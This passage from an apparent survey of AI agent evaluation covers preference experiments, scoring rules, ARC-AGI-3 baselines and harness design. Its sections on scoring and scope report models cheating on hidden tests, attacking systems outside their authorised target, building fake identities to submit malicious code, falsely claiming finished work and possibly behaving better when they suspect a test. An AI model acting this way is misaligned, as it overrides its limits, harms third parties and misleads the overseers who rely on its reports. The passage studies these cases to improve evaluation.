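Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let models act over a longer period. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times for each of three wordings. Consciousness was the most frequent theme in several of the answer sets. They then built a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to the model. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism. The model toured the rooms and then chose where to go and what to read.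 The researchers shuffled the rooms between sessions so that a habit of choosing a particular room number would not be mistaken for an interest in the room's contents.

In the first condition, the model explored freely. In the second, once it had read four letters, it received 200 coins and had to pay to enter a room: 20 coins for the room with its favourite topics, 2 for the room with criticism and 10 for each of the others. In the third, it started with no coins and earned them by entering rooms: 20 for the criticism, 2 for its favourite topics and 10 for each of the others. Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table shows the average share of letters each model read in the room with its favourite topics.

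| | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

In free exploration, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had named, while Sonnet 3.7 divided its reading almost equally among the rooms. With rewards, Sonnet 4 read more letters in the criticism room than in its favourite room (an average of 4.6 against 2.5), as did Sonnet 3.7 (5.8 against 2.3). Opus 4 still read slightly more in its favourite room (3.6 against 3.3).

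Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a share of about 25% suggests a strong preference, because the favourite room cost ten times as much as the cheapest or paid a tenth as much as the best. This argument depends on the coins being worth something to the model, and they acknowledge that they never explained what the coins were for. Opus 4 could also easily afford the rooms, finishing with between 128 and 198 of its 200 coins in the eight sessions that charged coins and had a recorded balance. A model that ignored the coins and read equally in every room would also reach 25%, and Sonnet 3.7, which had shown no clear favourite, reached 27%.

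The coins were close to the meaningless token described above, since the models could not spend them in the reward condition. Sonnet 3.7 still walked in and out of the criticism room, often without reading anything, and finished its ten-minute sessions with an average of 1,150 coins. Tagliabue and Dung concede that this was possible because they awarded coins for entering the room rather than for reading. But they argue that the models would all have behaved alike if only coins had mattered, whereas in one session Opus 4 stopped entering rooms and wrote that it had to resist accumulating coins.

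The design lacks two of the checks from animal research. First, each room had a single price and a single reward, so the results cannot show how large a payment would draw a model away from its favourite topics. Second, the criticism room paid the most in every reward session. Moving the highest payment to the repetitive tasks would show whether the models followed the coins or returned for the criticism itself.

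### Inability or lack of motivation

If a larger reward improves an agent's performance, the earlier low score did not show the limit of its ability. If performance stays the same, the agent may be unable to do better, or the reward may not matter to it. To separate these explanations, the evaluator needs independent evidence that the reward matters to the agent, such as its effect on a choice between two easy options. The experiment by Nahum and colleagues provides limited evidence of this kind. Money changed which task the models chose but did not reliably improve their work, so ignoring the offer cannot explain why their performance did not reliably rise.

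Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recommend starting with very easy tasks when an agent has not yet learned what earns the reward, so that it gets something right by chance, receives a reward and begins to concentrate on the task. They assume that the evaluator already knows what the agent finds rewarding, which is not always the case.

Asking the agent how motivated it is does not separate the two explanations either. Nahum and colleagues had models rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable when repeated, and their correlation with overall performance was between 0.33 and 0.41. But when the models rated the components of their motivation, interest and value correlated closely with mastery and lack of fear. The correlation with performance could therefore arise because models report higher motivation for tasks they have the ability to do well.

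A control task can show that an agent has the ability a test requires, provided the control is as complex as the test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, always picked 3 in Keeling and colleagues' control. Once the game included pain or pleasure, it frequently picked 1, which earns the fewest points. An agent would have no reason to choose 1 whether it cared about points, pleasure, avoiding pain or any mix of these. The researchers suggest that the model could not represent the more complicated game. Mikaelson and colleagues used a closer control, which kept the full wording of the test but set the intensity to zero. If a model still gives up points, it either has misunderstood the scale or is reacting to a word such as "deletion".

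The experiment with the rooms had similar problems. Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 did not take into account that one entry fee covered any number of letters. Some of their apparent sensitivity to price may therefore have come from poor arithmetic or from misunderstanding the rules.

### Preference, compliance or role-play

When an incentive changes a model's choice, the model may prefer one outcome, be following what it takes to be an instruction, or be playing a character who would choose that way. In a trial run by Tagliabue and Dung, Sonnet 3.7 usually stopped early and claimed to have read every letter. When they added a line saying there were 80 letters in total, it explored more, but treated the number as an order to read all 80, which is a clear sign of compliance.

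Varying who benefits from a task is one way to test for compliance. *Social Priors* (2026) offers models pairs drawn from 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, and makes them carry out the task they pick. It describes the tasks in one of four ways: a user needs the result, somebody else will use it, nobody will read it, or the model is doing the task for its own interest. A model that picks tedious work only when a user needs it is probably being helpful. If it picked the same kind of task under every description, the user's needs would be a weaker explanation. The study also presents every pair in both orders, to rule out a habit of picking the first task.

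Requiring a model to do what it chooses also guards against empty statements of preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) applied this requirement to twenty models from ten companies and found that all had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks. The paper suggests that many of these preferences are not easily explained by what developers trained the models to do. However, agreement between models is weak evidence that the preferences are their own, because models trained on similar human writing could have learned the same ideas about which jobs people enjoy.

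Stable preferences should also stay the same when the options change in irrelevant ways. If an agent picks tea over coffee three times out of four, adding a cup of cold, stale coffee to the menu should not change the ratio between the original two. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models made coherent choices about economic matters, but that adding a clearly inferior option routinely changed the odds between the original ones. The measured strength of a preference therefore depends on which other options the test includes. This does not show that the models have no preferences, since human choices can shift in the same way.

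Role-play is harder to rule out, because a well-played character also makes consistent choices. Keeling and colleagues describe a sceptical interpretation of their results, in which a model represents how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people and uses this to imitate them, without being motivated itself. Some sceptics argue that the trade-offs are no evidence of feelings at all, because language models process information so differently from humans. Keeling and colleagues call this objection hasty, since nobody yet knows enough about how large models work internally. They do not present the game as a test of whether models can feel, and they suggest looking for evidence inside the models. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) does this by tracing decisions in the same game within a single model.

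Tagliabue and Dung argue that if models were only completing patterns or adopting roles, their behaviour should vary more across situations than it did in the rooms. They admit that both accounts are flexible enough to fit the results. The models were less stable in their other experiment, a wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 under the basic instructions and 204 when it had to put its answers in a block of computer code. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether they measured wellbeing. They define a preference as a significant correlation between what a model states and what it chooses, and accept that their results are not strong evidence of preferences in a more demanding sense.

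## How the scoring rule changes behaviour and the meaning of a score

Changing the scoring rule changes how an agent behaves if it pursues a high score. If the agent knows nothing about the rule, its behaviour stays the same, but its score means something different.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Many tests of knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so an agent that does not know the answer can only gain by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence, because developers compare their models on benchmarks where a guess scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions.

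Their rule starts from a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an agent has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Probability of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
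|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −2 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Suppose two agents take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both know the same 60 answers and have no idea about the other 40. One guesses on those 40 and gets 10 right, while the other leaves them blank. Right-or-wrong grading puts the guesser ahead, 70 to 60. With the penalty, the guesser loses 3 points for each of its 30 wrong answers and gets 70 − 90 = −20, while the other agent still gets 60. The agents have the same knowledge, so both gaps come from their different tendencies to guess.

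A smaller penalty would give random guessing an average score of zero, which is what Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted for random behaviour. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and a threshold of t = 0.25 sets the penalty at one third of a point, so the expected score is 0.25 − 0.75/3 = 0. A threshold of 0.75 also discourages answers that are more likely right than wrong if their chance of being right is below 75%.

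The penalty also makes the score depend on how well the agent judges its chance of being right. An agent that is 80% sure but right only 60% of the time will answer, and will lose 0.6 points per question on average. A low total could mean that the agent knows little or that it is overconfident. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately would show which.

None of this affects an agent that has not been told about the penalty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from HealthBench, a test in which graders check answers to health questions against a list of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. It does not mention this adjustment in the prompts. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 led the newer GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6,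 and its answers were about 550 characters longer on average. After the adjustment, Sol led by 57.0 to 56.5. The answers were the same, so the ranking depended on how much weight OpenAI gave to brevity.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of exploration

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, a set of unfamiliar games that an agent must learn to play. Each game, called an environment, is a series of levels shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent can have up to five keys, an undo action and the option to select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning. If a level were a maze, the agent would first have to find out which coloured block it controlled, and then that reaching the exit ended the level.

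The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes the level in a actions, the agent earns (h/a)², up to 1.15. It earns nothing for a level it does not complete. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it earns (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count more because they depend on what the agent should have learned earlier. With five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the environment's score and the fifth makes up 5/15. The overall score is the average over all environments.

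The foundation squares the ratio because an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half the credit. The table assumes a baseline of 10 actions.

| Agent's actions | Credit without squaring | Credit with squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 91% | 83% |
| 12 | 83% | 69% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |

The last row illustrates the formula but would not occur in an official run. To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent on any level once it has used five times as many actions as people need, so this agent would be stopped after 50 actions and earn nothing.

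*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls the effect of squaring a "Quadratic Exploration Penalty". An action that only reveals what a key does counts as much as one that brings the agent closer to winning. Each extra action lowers the score most just above the human baseline. If the baseline is ten actions, the eleventh lowers the level's score by 17 percentage points and the twenty-first by about two.

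Exploring can still be worthwhile if the agent does it early. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions instead of 10 on the first of five levels. Its credit for that level falls from 100% to 25%, but the level has so little weight that the environment's score falls by only 5 points. If what the agent learned lets it finish the fifth level in 10 actions instead of 12, the score rises by 10 points. An agent that knew the rule would therefore do well to experiment on the first level and use few actions on later levels.

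The foundation's standard prompt doesn't tell models the scoring rule. It tells them that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, without mentioning the number of actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that models cannot see their score during play. A model that tries every key several times to be sure of its effect is therefore following its instructions. Its low score shows that it used many actions, but not that it would have needed as many if it had been asked to use few.

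The rule can still influence behaviour through the people who build agents. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts how the game will respond, then searches for a plan inside that program. The benchmark counts only actions in the game itself, so the search does not count against the agent. On the 25 public games, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with this harness and 58.7% with its usual coding harness. In one game level, an agent took 65 actions with the planning tools and 233 without them. An agent can therefore score higher by replacing trial and error in the game with computation outside it. The foundation deliberately chose to count only game actions, but a score based on time or computing cost could rank the same agents differently.

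In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, though only in the more favourable of two harnesses. ARC Prize found that recent models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to keep needing far more actions than people even after they could solve the games. For these recent models, whether they complete a level affects the score more than squaring does.

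### What the human baseline represents

ARC Prize has changed its definition of the human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each environment. Under the original rule of March 2026, the baseline for a level was the second-lowest number of actions that any of them needed. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline changed to the median person's number of actions on 14 April, and the maximum credit for a level rose from 1.0 to 1.15. The September post therefore describes the baseline as the median number of actions among players who completed the level.

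The documentation is more precise. ARC Prize uses the upper median, which is third place if four people complete the level and also third place if five do. Suppose four people finish in 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions, and an agent finishes in 20. Its credit depends on the definition:

| Definition of the baseline | Baseline | Agent's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best person | 14 | 49% |
| Ordinary median | 17 | 72% |
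| Upper median | 20 | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unusually efficient run, which might have been lucky, should not set the standard for a level. The higher cap lets an agent's good levels help make up for a weak one. Suppose an agent uses 10% fewer actions than the baseline on the first four of five levels and 20% more on the fifth. It scores 89.8% for the environment with a cap of 1.0 and 99.8% with a cap of 1.15.

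A score of 100% still does not represent the average person who took the test. The median leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, and the foundation accepted environments that as few as two of the ten people had fully solved. OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. It published this estimate alongside its own model's scores, which look better next to 48% than next to 100%, but one would expect the average to be below 100% because people who did not finish a level earn nothing for it and most of those slower than the median earn less than full credit.

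The people also worked under a different rule from the one that determined the baseline. They received $115 to $140 for a session and $5 for every environment they solved, with no bonus for using fewer actions. Some restarted levels anyway to find a more efficient solution. A few rushed through the session, giving up on difficult environments to attempt more of the easy ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes the rushing to a misunderstanding of the payment scheme and excludes those sessions. However, trying the easy environments first is a sensible way to earn the $5 bonuses.

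### Satisfying the scorer without doing the task

A scorer usually checks something narrower than the task. If a maze test only checks that the recorded position of a program's marker matches the exit, a program that can edit the position file can pass without finding a route. The ARC Prize Foundation anticipated a similar problem and capped the score for each level. If people need 20 actions for a level and an agent exploits a bug to finish in two, the squared ratio of human to agent actions is 100. Without the cap, that level would dominate the environment's average. With it, the agent still gets full credit for a level it did not really play.

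METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, encountered this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model used code concealed in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

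METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that an agent completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a person would need (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). An agent with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself may be much faster. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

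The treatment of cheating can move that crossing point a long way. Suppose that an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon is probably shorter than 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the four attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the time horizon is longer than 16 hours. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed much more:

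| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval extends beyond a year. The standard figure depends on METR having found all the cheating and on its decision to count cheating as failure. METR also believes that the harness prompts and the exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the same model might have produced different figures with other instructions.

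The three ways of handling cheating also measure different things. Counting it as failure measures how well the model does tasks within the rules, but understates its ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model can get past the scorer. Discarding the attempts would estimate honest ability only if the model were equally likely to cheat on tasks it could and could not solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding them removes failures and makes the time horizon look longer.

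METR instead judged Sol from benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the publication, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions or tone.

### OpenAI's test of staying within scope

An evaluator can plant an opportunity to cheat and record whether the agent takes it, instead of deciding afterwards how to count cheating. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports such a test for agents facing hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

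OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. It then placed a second flag outside the authorised target, in a service that was part of the surrounding infrastructure. Stealing this flag took about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so an agent was unlikely to do it by accident. Nothing explicitly told the agents to leave the service alone, but OpenAI expected a well-behaved agent to understand that it was off limits, however often its legitimate attempts failed.

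OpenAI's system card reports that, at the highest reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the second flag in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases. A scorer that accepted any flag would have rewarded Sol's successful attacks, and Astra's low success rate would have looked like simply a lack of skill. The test is useful because it records the violation separately from the result.

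OpenAI developed both models and published this evidence in material promoting the newer one. It wrote the test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on traps of this kind but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. It ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, and it acknowledges that two planted services provide limited evidence about other situations. Astra's written reasoning also often raised the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible, and a model may behave better when it identifies a task as a possible test than it would elsewhere.

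The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result, which OpenAI's system card also reports. The institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs, it created fake identities and made genuine contributions to a software project to gain its developers' trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. The results still show that 0% on OpenAI's test does not mean that Astra always stays within its scope.

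### Equal scores from different strategies

Cheating is an extreme case of a more general problem. Cherep and colleagues argue that two agents can earn the same score through strategies that differ in ways the evaluator cares about. In one of their scenarios, two agents fix a bug and are scored only on whether the program passes a set of tests. The first agent writes special cases for the inputs that failed. The second works out what kind of error caused the failures and corrects the underlying method. Both pass every test, but the first agent's program will probably fail on the next unusual input.

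They state the problem formally. Let π_A and π_B be the strategies of two agents, M the score, and φ a property that matters to the evaluator, such as robustness. If

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B),

then the score does not identify the property. Cherep and colleagues want evaluators to add a second measurement, B, derived from the record of what the agents did, such that

φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B).

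For the bug fixes, B could describe the size of the changes or how general the new code is. If the condition holds, two agents with the same B must share the property, but agents with different values of B may share it too, since one sound correction can be much longer than another. The condition is also demanding, because B has to differ between every two agents that differ in the property, and an evaluator can rarely be sure that it does.

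ARC-AGI-3 scores can hide differences of the same kind. Suppose one agent completes all five levels of an environment, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each, and earns 25%. Another matches the baseline on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the third, and never completes the fourth. It earns (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, which is also 25%. The first agent learned the whole game slowly, while the second learned the beginning quickly and then got stuck. The scores for each level would show this difference, and the foundation mentions this as a reason for calculating them separately.

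A different strategy can be just as good or better. Cherep and colleagues describe research on simulated walking robots in which a simple controller, which moves the legs in a fixed rhythm without using sensors, performed nearly as well as controllers trained by reward. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers did much worse, while the simple one was unaffected. Someone looking only at how the controllers worked might have preferred the trained ones because they respond to their surroundings.

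Outcome scores are useful because they allow many agents to be compared on the same terms, and Cherep and colleagues credit them with much of the progress in machine learning. They are also sufficient when only the outcome matters. For example, if a computer has checked every step of a mathematical proof, the proof is valid however the agent found it. Strategies, by contrast, are difficult to measure. Cherep and colleagues admit that reading records of behaviour is slow and subjective, and that automated methods may not yet be reliable.

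Evaluators could also keep outcome scores and add separate ones for success, robustness and compliance with the rules. Cherep and colleagues reply that two agents could still match on every score while using different strategies, and that evaluators can only score a property once they have identified it. For example, after the Hugging Face incident had shown that its agents might attack infrastructure outside the target, OpenAI used its second flag to count such attacks.

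## How observations and actions are presented

An agent can also earn a low score because it misreads the task, or because the harness misreads the agent.

### One step from state to action

Suppose a language model is one move from the exit of a maze and should go right. An error can occur when the harness encodes the maze, when the model reads the encoding, chooses a move or writes a reply, or when the harness looks for a command in that reply.

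| Where the step fails | Example | What the evaluator may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The harness leaves a wall out of the grid | The agent ignores walls |
| Perception | The model reads the marker's column as 4 instead of 3 | The agent chooses bad moves |
| Reasoning | The model reads the grid correctly but heads for a dead end | The agent chooses bad moves |
| Command format | The model writes "the exit is next to me" and gives no move | The agent doesn't know what to do |
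| Parsing | The model writes "not left, so right", and the harness executes "left" | The agent goes the wrong way |

Only the third example is a failure of reasoning. Parsing errors are possible wherever a harness has to find a command in ordinary text. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), mini-swe-agent, a small programming harness, extracts commands from the model's reply in this way.

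*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a November 2026 paper by independent researcher Harsidak Singh Banwait, describes a harness for the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. An early version of the harness calculated the size of the floor tiles from the screen. In one game, a gauge near the edge disrupted this calculation whenever the player moved, and the harness temporarily stopped giving the model information about which objects it could reach. The model then switched between conflicting interpretations of the layout.

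In the other case, Banwait tried to save space by replacing the model's earlier programs with short comments describing them. The model began to copy the comments instead of writing programs that the harness could run. It did so on 97.7% of turns and cleared none of 97 levels. This score is very weak evidence about how well the model could reason about the games, because the model had almost stopped giving commands.

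### Number grids in ARC-AGI-3

Banwait mainly argues that perception, rather than planning, limits how well models play ARC-AGI-3. A harness can send the 4,096 cells of a full screen as numbers that stand for colours. When it lists them row by row, a cell and the one directly below it are 64 numbers apart. The model has to reconstruct walls and shapes that a person sees at a glance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the first level of a maze-like game in four forms. The human baseline for this level is about 10 actions.

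| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of the terrain, gauges and colours | 12 |
| The same, and the ability to run Python programs | 6 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the numbers with a picture. However, this result comes from one level, and Banwait calls it a single exploratory trial, although he gives ranges for two of the forms. The last row also adds a new way of working out moves, so perception can't explain the drop from 12 actions to 6. Not all models do better with pictures, since the small "Thinking" model that Zhang and colleagues tested solved far more mazes from text.

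On a harder level of the same game, the model spent all its actions on irrelevant objects when it had only screenshots. When Banwait added a written briefing about the objects, the rules and the layout, the model cleared the level in 6 actions, so it could evidently plan once it had the right information. But players of ARC-AGI-3 are supposed to discover the rules for themselves, and the briefing gave them away, so the earlier failure may have come from poor exploration rather than poor perception.

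Banwait then compared nine ways of presenting the opening screens of two games. He wrote a seven-item answer key for each game, including the object the player controls, the goal and a winning plan. He gave each presentation 2 points for every item it described clearly and correctly, 1 for a partial description and −1 for a misleading one, so the maximum score across both games was 28.

| Presentation | Points | Text tokens per screen |
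|---|---|---|
| Every cell and object listed as text | 3 | 3,500 |
| Simplified map | 8 | 100 |
| Calculated facts, such as which objects the player can reach | 15 | 240 |
| Guesses about the role of each object | 20 | 380 |
| Map, facts and guesses together | 25 | 370 |

The answer key favours presentations that name the goal over those that leave the model to find it, so these points are a poor guide to how well a model would play. Banwait also knew which presentation he was grading, and had developed the presentations on the same two screens. On 23 other games, his software reconstructed every grid correctly, but it identified the player's object in only 6 of 14 keyboard games and fully predicted the effects of the keys in 1 of 16. He therefore has the harness present calculations as facts, and roles as guesses that the model can check with one action.

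Some of those facts also go beyond perception. To report that an object is "reachable in 6 steps", the software has to search for a route, which is part of planning.

Two runs on the 25 public games, both with the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, come closest to testing the effect of perception in complete games. Without the briefing and map, the agent saw a plain picture and a grid of letters, cleared 143 of 183 levels and scored 59.4%. With them, it cleared 138 levels but scored 63.5%, because it used fewer actions on the levels it cleared. The second run was also shorter and had extra safeguards against getting stuck. Because there was only one run of each kind, Banwait does not claim to have measured the effect.

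He also traces 72% of the points lost in the first run to levels that the agent never cleared. After reading the records of play, he attributes these failures to misperception. The agent restated its goal a median of eight times on those levels, compared with once on the levels it cleared. Misperception could explain this difference, but so could an agent that sees everything and has the wrong theory of the game.

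Results from other harnesses suggest that planning matters too. Zeng and colleagues removed parts of their Schema harness one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the highest human baselines. The full harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 59.2% without the tools that search for a plan, and to 52.4% without the check that stops a plan when the game departs from the model's prediction. They also tested Schema on DiG-bench, whose games appear as short strings of text and so leave very little to misperceive. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness.

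Raw numbers probably do handicap some models. The evidence that planning is not also a limit is much weaker.

### Screenshots and structured text

The harness can give an agent that operates a computer either a screenshot or the accessibility tree. The tree is a structured description of the buttons, menus and text on the screen, which operating systems and browsers produce for tools such as screen readers. With it, the agent can read that there is a "Save" button instead of recognising the button in a picture.

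*Tactile* (2026) warns that real applications often supply trees that are incomplete or out of date, and recommends combining them with vision. For example, if a drawing program's tree includes its menus but not its canvas, an agent with only the tree can't see the drawing.

The benefit of adding the tree depends on the model. In *ProjGuard* (2026), GPT-5.2 completed 59.0% of tasks with or without it, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 61.5% to 68.0%. Both models completed 56.4% when given screenshots with labels on the clickable items. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), labelled screenshots generally helped an agent called Agent S2 finish in fewer steps. This doesn't contradict the *ProjGuard* result, which measured success rather than the number of steps and used different agents. *OSWorld-Human* also found that the tree can add thousands of tokens to every step, so it may improve an agent's accuracy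 while slowing it down.

An evaluator can compare the two formats fairly only if agents have the same actions in both. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work on a desktop computer, gives agents the same mouse and keyboard actions and the same screen coordinates whether or not they receive the tree. If agents with the tree could also select a button by name, a higher score might come from easier clicking rather than from better information.

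### Commands for programming agents

*SWE-agent* (2024) showed that the actions available to an agent matter when it repairs software. Until then, the obvious interface was the shell, the text-based command line that programmers use. *SWE-agent* gave a language model its own commands for viewing, editing and searching files.

Such commands might help a model without changing its task. Suppose the task is to fix a bug on line 840 of a 2,000-line file. Printing the whole file would fill the model's context with irrelevant code, but a viewing command can show just the lines around the bug. An editing command can replace exactly the lines the model names and immediately report if the result is not valid code. A search command can return a short list of matches instead of pages of output.

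According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, SWE-agent was the first to show experimentally that redesigning the interface can substantially improve results without changing the model. SWE-agent was tested on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in software projects. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) says the gains extended to finding the right code, editing it and running tests.

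A year later, the same developers released mini-SWE-agent, which drops the special commands and gives the model only a shell. Its main loop is about 100 lines long. They reported that with Claude Sonnet 4 it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 problems. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model with an unpublished harness.

The two developers may have used different prompts, limits or numbers of attempts, so the five-point gap doesn't measure the value of a more elaborate harness. The 65% doesn't show that the special commands used in 2024 were unnecessary either, because the models had changed as well. Testing this would require running both harnesses with both an old and a new model. If, for example, the special commands raised the old model from 20% to 30% and the new one from 65% to 66%, the need for them would have largely disappeared.

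SWE-bench now has a full leaderboard that ranks whole systems, each with its own harness, and a "Bash Only" leaderboard that runs every model in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences between harnesses are not mistaken for differences between models.

However, a simple interface is not always enough. Zeng and colleagues tested three models on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the official basic harness, and between 86.1% and 99.2% with Schema. The basic harness has no tools for storing notes, running code or checking work, all of which a shell already provides in programming tasks.

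Smaller changes to the action interface can alter behaviour without affecting the score much. Banwait added a rule that interrupted a planned series of moves whenever the game returned to an earlier position. The model then sent single moves in 17.8% of its calls, up from 8.9%, but the number of levels it cleared only rose from 50 to 52 out of 97.

### How presentation changes choices

When a test measures a tendency, the way the options appear can determine the result. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated online shop in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Their software intercepts each web page and changes selected details before the agent sees it. The agent's task is to open two similar products in separate tabs and put the better one in the basket. The researchers varied the tab order and added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product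 to nudge the agent towards or away from it.

The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products and gave the same pairs to 30 people. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the probability of choosing a product.

| | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
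| Llama 4 Maverick | +5.2 | +64.7 | +30.2 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |

Only the nudge had a statistically significant effect on people, while most models relied heavily on ratings. When the researchers chose pairs with equal ratings, price became the main influence, and its effect rose to 75.5 points for GPT-5 and 93.2 for Llama 4 Maverick. When they made the prices equal too, the nudge shifted GPT-5's choices by 53.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 55.9. A weak effect can therefore occur simply because the agent had a stronger reason for its choice.

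GPT-4.1 Nano chose products almost entirely by the order of the tabs and seems indifferent to quality and price. If the better product had always come first, the model would have appeared to be very good at choosing products. Randomising the tab order prevents evaluators from mistaking a response to position for good judgement.

Cherep and colleagues call the models strongly biased. That is fair for the effect of order, which has nothing to do with the products, but less clear for the other effects. Choosing the cheaper of two products with equal ratings is sensible, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", one of the strongest nudges, is a real benefit. The strongest nudge said the product was a top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, which is some evidence of quality. The researchers point out that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective quality, but the agents had little other information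 to use.

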